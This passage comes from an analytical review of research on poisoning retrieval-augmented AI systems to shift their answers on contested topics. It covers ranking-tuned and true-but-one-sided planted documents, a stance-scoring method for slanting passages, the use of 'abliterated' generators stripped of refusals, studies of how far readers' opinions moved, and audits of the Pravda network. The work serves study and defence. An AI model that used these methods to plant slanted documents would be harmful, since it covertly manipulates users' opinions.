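| Without removing questions already on the target side | 40.4% | 27.0% |
| Without ranking edits | 16.1% | 17.4% |

Removing the reasoning links barely changed how many questions the documents reached, but the answers moved a fifth less, so the documents' content must have become less persuasive. Grouping the questions by similarity alone made the documents reach more questions than the full attack did, but the answers still moved less. The researchers attribute this to documents that match many questions but join subjects without a coherent argument.

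Removing the ranking edits halved the share of questions reached. The retrieval-overlap links also mattered mainly for retrieval. Improving a document's ranking can evidently weaken its argument.

A serious problem with these numbers is that at least 19% of the answers must have moved without any planted document in their context. The full attack's coverage in this experiment is 52.6%, but planted documents reached only 33.4% of the questions. Without the ranking edits, the gap is wider, with a coverage of 44.9% and only 16.1% of the questions reached.

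Elsewhere in the paper, the full attack on political topics reaches exactly the same share of questions, but with a coverage of 27.7% and an ASV of 19.0%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the lower ASV is the right one for comparison, five of the six reduced versions did better than the full attack. More likely, the researchers scored the answers differently for all versions in this experiment and didn't report it. The retrieval column is probably sound, but the evidence on persuasion is much weaker.

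### More planted documents, more retrieved passages

The attack's effect grew with the number of planted documents. ASV was 13.8% with five documents, 25.4% with fifteen and 28.6% with twenty. The last five documents added only about three percentage points, as expected if the attacker covers the most central questions first. The efficiency index in this test matches the one for the political topics, and on that basis doubling the budget from ten documents to twenty raised coverage from about 28% to about 36%.

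Gong and colleagues also varied k, the number of passages the generator reads. A planted document reached 17.0% of the questions with one passage and 41.8% with nine. ASV, however, peaked at 20.4% with seven passages and fell to 18.0% with nine.

Raising k lets in planted documents that ranked just below the old cut-off, but it also adds ordinary passages that compete with them. One planted document is a fifth of what the generator reads when k is five and a ninth when k is nine. If this test also used the political topics with "opposing" as the target, opinion moved by 0.57 of a step per question reached at five passages and by 0.43 at nine. At some point the loss per question outweighs the gain from reaching more questions.

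It is uncertain exactly where the effect peaks, because ASV stayed between 18% and about 20% from five passages to nine, and the paper gives no confidence intervals or repeated runs. A cautious reading is that the effect stops growing somewhere between five and nine passages.

Results on dilution vary across other poisoning studies. *PIDP-Attack* (2026), which combines planted documents with prompt injection, also found that success can rise and then fall as k grows. In *DenialRAG* (2026), which concerns factual questions, a planted passage kept a success rate of 87% to 93% with the model Mistral-7B however many clean passages surrounded it. The passage was written as a correction of the model's existing belief, and the researchers ensured that it was always retrieved. Dilution may matter more for opinions, because an answer to a contested question can include each side, while a factual answer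 has to settle on one claim. Even so, the answers in DiscourseFlip still shifted at nine passages, so reading more documents is a weak defence.

### How far the answers moved

The ASV percentages are almost certainly hundredths of one step, as the entertainment result discussed earlier suggested. Gong and colleagues had also reported ASV in steps in the Topic-FlipRAG experiments. The sports result supports this reading too. If its ASV of 41.7% were a share of the full scale, at least three quarters of the answers that changed would have had to move all the way from supporting to opposing.

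With BGE and Llama, ASV values of 16.7% and 25.6% mean that the average answer moved by 0.17 and 0.26 of a step, or 8% and 13% of the full range. With Qwen3-Embedding, it moved by less than a tenth of a step.

Comparing ASV with coverage also shows that some answers moved away from the target. With BGE and Qwen3-8B, 26.9% of the answers moved toward "supporting", each by at least one step, yet ASV was only 7.5%. Movement in the opposite direction must have cancelled more than 70% of the gain. Unless the 7.5% is a misprint, the attack changed many answers in that condition but produced little net shift in opinion.

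### Generators with their refusals removed

Gong and colleagues describe the two generators as widely used instruction-tuned models, but their reference list gives an "abliterated" version of each. Abliteration finds the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing requests and removes it, so the model seldom refuses. Independent developers made both versions by modifying the models that Meta and Alibaba released.

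An ordinary model might decline to take sides on some political questions, especially about a named politician. The modified generators are less likely to decline, and the prompt's instruction to treat the documents as absolute truth further encourages them to comply.

Abliteration can change more than refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared ordinary and abliterated models on a task with nothing to refuse. In both model families, the abliterated versions used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Their stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. The abliterated models came from huihui-ai, which also developed DiscourseFlip's Qwen3 generator. A generator that hedges less will probably give fewer neutral answers and more that count as supporting or opposing, which could enlarge the opinion shifts.

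The size and even the direction of this bias are unknown, because DiscourseFlip makes no comparison with the original models. Rerunning the answers with the original models would take little work, since the planted documents would stay the same. The retrieval results don't depend on the generator.

### From a neighbouring question to the root topic

DiscourseFlip's main claim is that shifting a system's answers to questions about subtopics also shifts its opinion on the root topic. The experiments on answers don't establish this, because each question must mention its subtopic but refers to the root topic only where that seems necessary. An answer that calls Microsoft's shares overpriced makes an AI bubble somewhat more plausible, but one company's shares can be overpriced even if the market as a whole is not.

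The scoring is also ambiguous. The attacker has one target for the whole network, either "supporting" or "opposing", and the formula gives each answer one score without specifying which proposition the answer supports. For example, an answer that favours buying Microsoft shares supports the proposition that they are a good investment, but it works against an attacker promoting the idea of a bubble. If the labelling model judged answers against the subtopic rather than the root topic, some answers counted as successes may have worked against the attacker.

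There is some evidence that a model's views on part of a topic and on the whole topic can change by different amounts. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) recorded debates between language models and found that a model could accept a particular argument without changing its stated position on the topic by as much. The models were not answering from planted documents, so the finding only shows that the two measures can differ.

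Reporting the answers to the root question separately would be a more direct test, because that question is one of about 146 and even a complete reversal would barely affect the averages. Researchers could also have a system answer several neighbouring questions in one conversation and then ask it about the root topic. In a study with 81 students, Gong and colleagues examined whether the shift carries over to people.

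## Experiments with true but one-sided documents

FlippedRAG, Topic-FlipRAG and DiscourseFlip all tune their documents to a surrogate retriever. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested a simpler attack, adding short, one-sided documents without editing them to rank higher. The documents made only claims that their sources supported. Seven such documents per topic moved the average answer by about a third of a step. An attacker seems to need neither falsehoods nor edits for ranking, at least in a small collection.

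### The injected documents

The corpus held an average of about 35 ProCon documents for each of the 42 topics and tens of thousands of texts from Natural Questions. A language model wrote seven documents for each side of each topic from ProCon passages, so they mostly reword arguments ProCon had already listed. The researchers injected two, four, five or seven of these documents per topic, always on one side at a time.

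The two annotators confirmed the slant of 252 of the 588 documents, three for each side of each topic, and compared the claims with their sources. After re-examining documents initially flagged for factual problems or thin evidence, they concluded that the sources supported every verifiable claim. The paper doesn't say how many documents were flagged. A claim that its source supports can still be false, because ProCon's passages are themselves arguments.

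### More documents, larger shifts

The table gives stance scores for Claude Opus 4.8, the main generator, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each shift is the difference from the score without poisoning, +0.043.

| Injected per topic | Poisoning share | Score, target "supporting" | Shift | Score, target "opposing" | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 (+0.014 to +0.215) | +0.072 | -0.129 (-0.234 to -0.019) | -0.172 |
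| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 (+0.124 to +0.335) | +0.187 | -0.197 (-0.301 to -0.086) | -0.240 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 (+0.187 to +0.409) | +0.254 | -0.234 (-0.343 to -0.119) | -0.277 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 (+0.260 to +0.483) | +0.330 | -0.325 (-0.429 to -0.215) | -0.368 |

A shift of 0.330 over 210 questions is about 69 steps in total, which could be 69 answers that each moved one step or about 35 that switched sides. Measured from the baseline, the opposing documents moved the answers further than the supporting documents did at every level, although the supporting documents look more effective in the raw scores.

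The intervals for neighbouring levels overlap heavily, so the data don't show that five documents have a larger effect than four. The overall trend is better supported because the four scores fell in the expected order in both directions. If the number of documents made no difference, that order would occur by chance one time in 24 for each direction.

The baseline is the least reliable number in the comparison. It comes from an earlier run, the researchers have no record of the exact model version used, and they give no interval for it.

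### What the poisoning share leaves out

The poisoning share counts only a topic's ProCon documents and leaves out the neutral Wikipedia articles on the same topic, which can also appear in the top five. With 30 ProCon documents on a topic, two injected documents make up 6% of the total and seven make up 19%.

Reaching the same share on the open web would take far more documents. DiscourseFlip's corpus had about 17,000 passages per topic, and an attacker would need to add almost 4,000 to reach 18.9%. The attacker may not need that share, though, because the effect depends on how many injected documents reach the generator. Even without its ranking edits, DiscourseFlip reached 16% of the political questions in that corpus, but nobody has repeated the experiment by Yang and colleagues on a collection of that size.

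At the highest level of poisoning, an average of 1.7 of the five documents that the generator read (35%) were injected when the target was "supporting", and 1.4 (28%) when it was "opposing". Both percentages are well above the 18.9% share, so the injected documents ranked better than the average ProCon document even though nobody had tuned them.

Their form may explain this, since a compact text on a single point may match a question better. They run from 45 to 82 words, while the ProCon entries range from almost nothing to 361. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, also cite earlier findings that embedding retrievers tend to favour text written by language models. Articles by human campaigners might rank lower, and Yang and colleagues say that slanted human writing still needs to be tested. They also note that they used a single retriever, only English text and one source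 of questions.

The injected documents were usually a minority of what the generator read. By contrast, PoisonedRAG needs its texts to outnumber the correct ones, according to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. On a contested topic, a minority of poisoned documents can be enough because some sincere documents support the same side. For example, if the top five documents include two supporting, two opposing and one neutral, replacing one opposing document with a poisoned one gives the supporting side a majority of three to one.

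### Five generators

Yang and colleagues gave the same retrieved documents to four other models at the 18.9% share. They did not test these four without poisoning, so each model's shift from its own baseline is unknown. The gap between the two scores can be measured without a baseline, because a model's general leaning raises or lowers both scores.

| Generator | Target "supporting" | Target "opposing" | Gap |
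|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | -0.314 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | -0.424 | 0.79 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | -0.353 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | -0.325 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | -0.095 | 0.41 |

Gemma 4 hardly moved toward "opposing", and the interval for its score, from -0.188 to 0.000, only just reaches zero. Gemma also had the lowest score when the documents supported the proposition, so it apparently followed the documents less in general, and a leaning toward "supporting" can't be the whole explanation. Refusals don't explain the result either, because the researchers left out only nine of Gemma's answers in the "opposing" run, and counting all nine as opposing would lower the score only to about -0.13.

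The other four models, each from a different developer, responded to a similar degree. They are much newer than the small 2024 models in the FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG experiments, so the problem persists in newer and larger models.

### When nearly all the documents come from the attacker

Wu and Saxena tested one-sided passages on 452 open-ended questions, with 4,662 Wikipedia pages as the corpus. For each question, they injected one, five or ten passages that a language model wrote to address that exact question. This makes the attack more targeted than the one by Yang and colleagues, but it still needs no access to the retriever.

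To choose a slant, the attacker generates eight passages with different views on the question and finds the direction u in the embedding space along which they differ most. The score of a passage d is its position along that direction:

PS(d) = u · E(d)

The attacker has a model write variants of the passage at one extreme. Wu and Saxena use the same kind of score to measure the answers. The score would be misleading if the passages differed mainly in subject matter rather than stance, but it correlated closely with GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly passages supported or opposed a proposition (rank correlation 0.90). The researchers did not check it against human ratings.

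When the attacker injected five passages per question, more than 90% of the top five retrieved passages were the attacker's. The table shows how far the answers moved, as a percentage of the average strength of the slant in unpoisoned answers. The first number is for one end of the scale and the second for the other.

| Generator | 1 passage | 5 passages | 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79 / 100 | 132 / 179 | 140 / 178 |
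| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67 / 92 | 125 / 203 | 132 / 203 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40 / 36 | 115 / 185 | 122 / 201 |

Going from five passages to ten added little, since five could already fill the generator's context. Wu and Saxena conclude that models of every size are similarly vulnerable. That fits the results for five and ten passages, but a single passage moved GPT-4.1 only about half as far as the smaller models. A larger model may be better at weighing one slanted text against four others, but this doesn't help when all five take the same side. The shift occurred even though the prompt told the models to think critically.

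The formula for the shift leaves out direction, as ASV does in Topic-FlipRAG, so random variation could inflate the measured shift. The inflation is probably small, since the shift fell to 4% in a run where a filter removed most of the injected passages.

The evidence that these passages were true is weaker than in the study by Yang and colleagues. Wu and Saxena instructed the model to be accurate and then ran an automatic fact-checker on each sentence. The checker reached no verdict on almost 70% of the sentences. It judged 73% to 79% of the rest to be supported, compared with 63% for the genuine Wikipedia pages. Since it rejected more than a third of the Wikipedia claims it judged, the comparison shows that the passages don't stand out as false but is only weak evidence of their accuracy.

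### BadRAG's selective facts

The idea of slanting answers with true material dates back to at least 2024. In *BadRAG*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected real but biased news articles and built ten passages from them for each target topic. On questions about Donald Trump, the share of answers with a negative tone rose from 0.22% to 72% for GPT-4 and from 0.03% to 52.5% for Claude 3 Opus.

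By comparison, passages written to be negative produced negative answers only 4.19% of the time. Xue and colleagues think the model recognised these passages as malicious, and that real articles seemed credible and had probably been in its training data. They tested neither explanation, but the result suggests that true material can influence a well-aligned model more than invented attacks can.

BadRAG is weaker evidence on whether an attacker can succeed without ranking tricks, because its passages also contained text optimised with full access to the retriever. It also measures tone, and Chen and colleagues object that it manipulates sentiment but not opinion. An answer can describe a policy's critics at length, and so sound negative, without opposing the policy.

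### What makes a model adopt a document

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models a contested question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with one web paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no". A paragraph's win rate is the share of opposing paragraphs it beats:

WR(p) = average over opposing paragraphs p′ of I[the answer given p and p′ sides with p]

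The researchers used 2,208 paragraphs on 238 questions for Llama 2, and slightly different sets for the four other models. They identified the features associated with a high win rate, then edited paragraphs to see which changes raised it.

**Relevance.** Paragraphs whose embeddings were closer to the question's won more often with every model except GPT-4. Adding a sentence that named the question, or one that made the paragraph's stance obvious, raised the win rate substantially, though the argument was almost unchanged. Retrievers select documents by the same kind of similarity, so an attacker who matches a document's wording closely to the question can make it both more likely to be retrieved and more influential on the answer.

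Adding scientific references, extra information or a more objective tone had no effect or made paragraphs slightly less convincing to the models. People tend to treat such features as signs of credibility. If the models give them no weight, a careful document from the other side is no more persuasive to them than a crude one.

Wan and colleagues tested each pair of documents in both orders because earlier work had shown that models favour documents in certain positions. This cancels the effect of position but doesn't measure it. The generator in the Yang experiment received the documents in ranked order, so part of an injected document's influence may come from its place near the top.

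The experiment was limited to two paragraphs at a time, forced yes or no answers and models from 2023. GPT-4, by far the strongest model tested, was an exception, which is a reason to doubt that relevance matters as much for current models.

**Number and content of arguments.** In a newer study without retrieval, *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote three to seven one-sentence arguments for one side of each of 30 historical, political and religious questions, and gave them to five models before asking the question. Response change showed no consistent trend with the number of arguments, and three were sometimes enough to change a response.

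To test whether the models were merely agreeing with what the user seemed to believe, Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones about a different question. This reduced the models' support for the proposition, which suggests that much of the effect came from the content of the arguments.

The effect of the arguments also depended on how the prompt presented them. When gpt-oss-120b had to answer yes or no, it answered yes to 4 of the 30 questions without arguments and to 18 when the prompt included the arguments as a block of text. It answered yes to only 5 when the prompt presented the arguments as a conversation in which the model had already agreed to each one.

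**Prior leaning.** Llama 3.3 70B answered "no" to 27 of these questions before it saw any arguments and to 17 after it saw them. One-sided arguments can therefore overcome a clear initial leaning, but across the models and settings, most opinions that started out negative or neutral stayed that way. BadRAG's results also suggest that initial leanings matter, because the share of negative answers rose to about 80% for questions about TikTok but only 28% for questions about Chinese people. Xue and colleagues suggest that models have firmer dispositions on race, which has long been debated, than on a fairly new company.

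A model could also compensate for one-sided evidence by becoming less confident. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models given only part of the relevant evidence raised their confidence in much the same pattern as models given all of it. The partial evidence pointed to a correct answer, so the study is only an analogy for a slanted set of documents. But it suggests that models don't readily detect missing evidence.

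### Why faithfulness carries the skew

RAG systems are supposed to follow their sources, but a faithful summary of unbalanced documents is also unbalanced, as with Topic-FlipRAG. Yang and colleagues point out that common automatic tests of RAG systems check whether an answer agrees with its documents, so an answer that accurately restates five one-sided documents can receive the highest score.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Let D be the average stance of the documents, P the stance the generator would take without them, and w the weight it gives to the documents:

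answer = w · D + (1 − w) · P

If poisoning shifts D by 0.3, the answer shifts by 0.3w. The generator can reduce this shift only by lowering w, but then it also makes less use of accurate new information. A user who asks about a law passed last month needs w to be high.

The Yang experiment allows a rough estimate of w. D differed by about (1.74 + 1.42) / 5 = 0.63 between the two directions of poisoning, assuming that the injected documents displaced documents with a similar average stance in both cases. The answers differed by 0.41 for Gemma and by 0.70 to 0.81 for the other models. Dividing by 0.63 gives a w of about 0.65 for Gemma and between 1.1 and 1.3 for the others.

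A weight above 1 means the answers exaggerated the imbalance in the documents, which can easily happen when a short answer has to reach a conclusion. For example, three supporting documents and two opposing ones have an average stance of only +0.2, but an answer that gives the majority view counts as +1. In Topic-FlipRAG, the answers moved only about half as far as the documents. The difference may come from the generators, or from Yang and colleagues' instruction to answer directly in three to five sentences, which leaves little room for the minority view.

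### Where advocacy ends

Suppose a health charity publishes seven accurate articles in favour of over-the-counter birth control, and a RAG service collects them. The effect on the service's answers could be the same as in the experiment, although most people would call the charity's work ordinary advocacy.

There is a good case for not treating such material as an attack. Publishing true arguments for one side is how public debate normally works, and opponents are free to publish their own. Operators who removed documents for being one-sided would be deciding how much advocacy each topic may have. An average stance of zero is also not always the right target, because on some contested questions the evidence favours one side, and a balanced set of documents would misrepresent that evidence.

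The opposing argument is that RAG removes the checks that make advocacy tolerable. Someone who visits the charity's website can see who wrote the articles and discount them accordingly. The generator in the Yang experiment received only the body of each document, without a title, and Wan and colleagues likewise left out web addresses and dates. Seven articles from one author can then look like seven independent sources. Wu and Saxena compare their attack to selective reporting in journalism, but their attacker's passages have to blend in with other people's, whereas a newspaper publishes its selection under its own name.

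Concealment is therefore a better dividing line than one-sidedness. A campaign can publish seven articles under its own name as advocacy, but it is faking agreement if it publishes them under seven invented names. The setting also matters, since adding documents to a hospital's private library without permission is wrong whatever they contain.

This line is hard to enforce, because readers can't tell from a document's text who was behind it. Seven volunteers who sincerely write similar articles would shift the answers just as far as one person with seven accounts. Search optimisation is also a large grey area, because businesses openly rewrite accurate pages to match the questions people ask. Wan and colleagues mention one remedy, retrieving only from trusted sources. That would keep out most invented authors, but also small campaigns with accurate things to say, and people disagree about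 which sources deserve trust.

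## Experiments with human readers

An attacker who wants to change opinions needs people to read the slanted answers and be persuaded by them. The papers on the three main opinion attacks each include a study of whether this happens. In all three, people who used the poisoned system ended up closer to the target stance. But each group had only about 27 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and none of the studies checked whether the effect lasted.

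### Ratings taken only after use

In *FlippedRAG*, Chen and colleagues divided 54 people into two equal groups and had them use a RAG question-answering service. One group used the service before the researchers poisoned its documents and the other used it afterwards. Both groups then rated their views on three topics from 1 to 7. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong and colleagues used groups of the same size, made up of college students, and covered two topics. Each student completed three rounds of questions and answers on a topic before rating their views on it. Participants in both studies didn't know the purpose of the experiment.

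The table gives each group's average rating, converted to a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). One point on the original scale equals 0.17.

| Study | Topic | Target stance | Clean system | Poisoned system | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlippedRAG | Genetically modified organisms | Supporting | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |
| FlippedRAG | Corporate income tax | Opposing | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
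| FlippedRAG | Medical aid in dying | Opposing | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| Topic-FlipRAG | Becoming vegetarian | Supporting | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.16 | about 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Topic-FlipRAG | Colonising space | Opposing | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.17 | about 0.04 to 0.30 |

The FlippedRAG intervals are calculated from the standard deviations in the paper. Topic-FlipRAG gives only the means in its text, so its intervals are calculated with a standard deviation of about 0.23, on the assumption that opinions varied as much as in FlippedRAG.

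FlippedRAG's abstract says that the attack caused a "20% shift in user cognition". The paper doesn't show the calculation, but the three gaps average 0.20. If that average is the source of the 20%, the figure measures distance on the rating scale, not the share of people who changed their minds. Much of the shift comes from the topic of medical aid in dying, and the other two topics average only 0.13.

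All three FlippedRAG gaps were statistically significant at the 5% level. The gap on genetically modified organisms was barely significant (p ≈ 0.04) and would not be significant after a standard correction for running three tests. The evidence is much stronger for medical aid in dying, because chance would very rarely produce a two-point gap between groups of this size.

That gap is surprisingly large for an attack tuned to one wording of each question, since such triggers seem to work much worse on other wordings. The participants may have asked the prepared question or something close to it.

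### Why earlier opinions matter

Comparing two groups after use gives an unbiased estimate if participants are randomly assigned to the systems, but neither paper's description of its study mentions random assignment. If opinions vary as much as they did in FlippedRAG, even two randomly assigned groups of 27 have about a one-in-three chance of differing by more than 0.06 in average opinion before anyone uses the service.

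Gong and colleagues write that the clean group "originally" showed strong support for colonising space and that the attack reduced support to 0.59. But the two averages come from different people, and the researchers didn't measure what either group thought beforehand.

Asking people for their views before and after they use the model removes most of this noise, because each person's first rating is a baseline for the second. For example, if the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, comparing the changes in each group reduces the margin of error from about 0.13 to about 0.08. But the first rating may lead participants to guess what the study is about, or to repeat their earlier answer to be consistent.

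Gong and colleagues used this design in *DiscourseFlip*, a randomised study of 81 college students. One group used a clean system and another used a poisoned one. Both groups rated Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James before and after four rounds of questions about each. A third group used the poisoned system and looked for signs of manipulation. The paper's percentages are consistent with 27 students per group.

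In the poisoned group, 51.85% of the students moved toward the target stance, which matches 14 out of 27 (95% interval, 34% to 69%). A one-point move counts as much as a five-point move, and people often give slightly different ratings when they answer the same question twice. Interpreting the percentage therefore requires the same figure for the clean group, but the text describes opinions in that group only as largely stable.

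The average shift was 22.57% for Biden and 23.72% for James, but these could be averages over all 27 students or over only the 14 who moved toward the target. If they cover all 27, those 14 must have moved by at least 2.6 points each on average, which is a lot on a seven-point scale. If they cover only the 14, the average over the whole group is at most about 12% of the scale. The second reading fits the figures slightly better. If the 14 students moved a total of 19 points on one topic and 20 on the other, the averages would be 22.6% and 23.8%, and no whole-number totals over 27 students come as close.

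If the students asked about Biden directly, the study tested only whether slanted answers about Biden affect opinions of him, not whether slanted answers on related subjects do.

### Whether readers notice

The third group in the DiscourseFlip study had to judge whether the system's answers were normal or deliberately manipulated.

| Judgement | Joe Biden | LeBron James |
|---|---|---|
| Named the true target | 22.2% | 7.4% |
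| Suspected manipulation about something else | 51.9% | 40.7% |
| Considered the answers normal | 25.9% | 51.9% |

Gong and colleagues conclude that the attack is well camouflaged because few students identified the target. The 95% intervals for the share who did are wide, roughly 11% to 41% for Biden and 2% to 23% for James, but both stay below 50%.

However, 74% of the students suspected manipulation in the answers about Biden, and 48% did so for James. The task itself encouraged suspicion, and no group judged a clean system in the same way, so we don't know how many students would have suspected ordinary answers too. The scoring may also be too strict, because a student who noticed slanted answers on a neighbouring subject would presumably be marked as naming the wrong target, even though the attack is designed to slant those answers too.

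These students didn't report their own opinions, so the study can't show whether suspicion made them harder to influence.

### Biased search results

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five earlier experiments on biased search rankings, conducted in two countries. The rankings shifted the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and the researchers could mask the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it. This 20% measures a change in voting preferences, so it isn't comparable with FlippedRAG's 20%.

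In one experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, only 8.6% of participants noticed the bias in the search results, and their preferences shifted even further on average than those of the other participants. A later replication, *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, suggests that this may be because people trust computer output too much. It is also possible that the people who read the results most closely were both more likely to notice the bias and more exposed to it. The finding is a reason to doubt that noticing bias protects people, though it doesn't show that noticing makes them easier to influence.

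Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, replicated the effect in larger samples, as part of three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. They attribute it largely to the order of the search results. Someone using a search engine can still scroll down and open a page that argues the other side, whereas a RAG system chooses a few documents and gives the reader a summary of them.

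A single direct answer is a closer parallel to the output of a retrieval-augmented language model. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments with 1,736 Americans who got an answer from a box above the search results or from a voice assistant. The answers influenced participants' opinions and votes, which the researchers call the answer bot effect.

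To make sure that participants were undecided, they asked them to choose between two candidates for prime minister of Australia after reading basic information about both. People who know so little about the candidates are probably easier to sway than people with settled views. The students in the attack studies may also have been easier to sway. Most of the researchers behind those studies work at Wuhan University in China, and if they recruited students there, the participants may have held weaker views on American figures such as Biden than American voters do.

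### When a model is asked to persuade

Recent trials of AI persuasion are much larger than the attack studies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. It also cites earlier trials in which chatbots shifted voter preferences, led people to adopt or reject conspiracy beliefs, and got them to sign petitions or donate money.

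In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, talked by text with a human or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. Members of the public recruited online raised agreement by 4.7 points more than the control conversations did, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13.

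The student studies therefore report effects at least this large. Topic-FlipRAG's gaps were 16% and 17% of the scale and FlippedRAG's averaged 20%, although their systems only summarised slanted documents and were not designed to persuade anyone. The topics, participants and control groups all differed, but small samples may explain much of the difference in results. In FlippedRAG, a gap had to reach 11% to 16% of the scale, depending on the topic, to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 5%, any significant result would have overestimated it at least twofold.

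A poisoned summary probably has a smaller effect than a persuader. A persuader can respond to each person's objections, use anything the model learned in training and pursue the same goal throughout the conversation. A summary answers the user's question from the retrieved documents and often includes the other side. Many answers also stay unchanged under attack. In DiscourseFlip's main results, at most a third of the answers moved toward the target when averaged over all domains, so the average effect on a service's users would be smaller than the effect on someone who reads only slanted answers. If the researchers chose topics on which their attacks worked well, the user studies would overstate the average effect further.

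Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI systems' advantage over human debaters mainly to the amount of information the systems supplied. The systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited a system to about 51 words per message and to human writing speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A slanted RAG answer also supplies information, so it could influence readers without any persuasive technique. A few short answers would probably have less effect than a long conversation, however.

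RAG users may also be less guarded, because they expect information from a search service and may not treat a one-sided answer as cautiously as they would an opponent's argument. None of these studies measured how much this matters. A direct test would randomly assign people to an AI persuader, a poisoned RAG system or a clean one, using the same topics for every group and collecting ratings before and after.

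Participants may also report the view they think the researchers want to hear, and the attack studies measured only self-reported opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues partly address this concern with a study of real donations, in which AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

### Warnings, citations and the passage of time

None of the three attack studies tested whether warnings, citations or disclosure reduce the effect. Epstein and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on search in 2017, testing design changes meant to suppress the influence of biased rankings. Citations may not help much, because the cited documents can look normal. A warning that the sources mostly take one side might be more useful, since readers can't learn that from any single document.

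After the FlippedRAG study, Chen and colleagues told all participants how the attack worked and let them ask to see the clean system's answers. They don't report collecting a third set of ratings at that point, so the study doesn't show whether people's views returned to something close to the clean group's once they knew about the manipulation.

The attack studies also don't show how long the shifts last, because participants gave their ratings after using the system and the researchers didn't contact them again. The main result in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment also comes from ratings given right after the conversation. An opinion that moves by one point may move back within days, especially if the person had hardly thought about the topic before. Debriefing makes it harder to study how long a shift lasts, because any later rating partly reflects what participants have learned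 about the attack. Researchers would need to postpone the debriefing until after the follow-up, which requires an ethics board to agree that participants can safely remain misled for that long.

Repeated use could instead strengthen the effect. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025) reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences. Its experiments included simulations of Twitter and of a voice assistant. This finding is most relevant to attacks such as DiscourseFlip, which slant answers to many related questions in the same direction. A regular user of a poisoned service could see far more of these answers than the students did in four rounds.

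## Observations of deployed chatbots and AI search

The students in the attack studies used systems whose documents the researchers controlled. Outsiders can't control the documents that ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's AI summaries use, so they can only ask these services questions and examine the answers and citations. Their audits show that live services sometimes repeat claims from planted pages and often cite state propaganda. But most of the audits are about false claims rather than opinions, and very few can show that a particular document caused a particular answer.

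When an AI answer links to a Russian site, the linked page may be meant to influence AI systems, or it may be ordinary propaganda written for people. Businesses also rewrite their pages to appear in AI answers, with no political aim. The evidence differs a lot between these cases.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of planting is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network only republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It put out 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people seem to read them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

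The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, suggested in February 2025 that the network's real audience was machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", the mass production of false narratives online to change what language models write. Its main argument is that the sites are so awkward for human readers that people can hardly be the intended audience, a point it repeats in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the group's researchers wrote more cautiously of a "potential intent".

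People with other motives could build similar sites. Republishing helps sanctioned outlets such as RT and Sputnik get around restrictions, and a huge article count may impress whoever pays for the network.

The term "grooming" also covers two ways the articles may reach a chatbot's answers, through the model's training data or through live web search. Only the second is poisoning of a retrieval-augmented system. Miller also makes this distinction in *AI Manipulation*.

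In March 2025, the ratings company NewsGuard said it had confirmed the suspicion. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The remark shows that someone close to Russian officials had the idea, but not that the network's operators were acting on it, and Dougan had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

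### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

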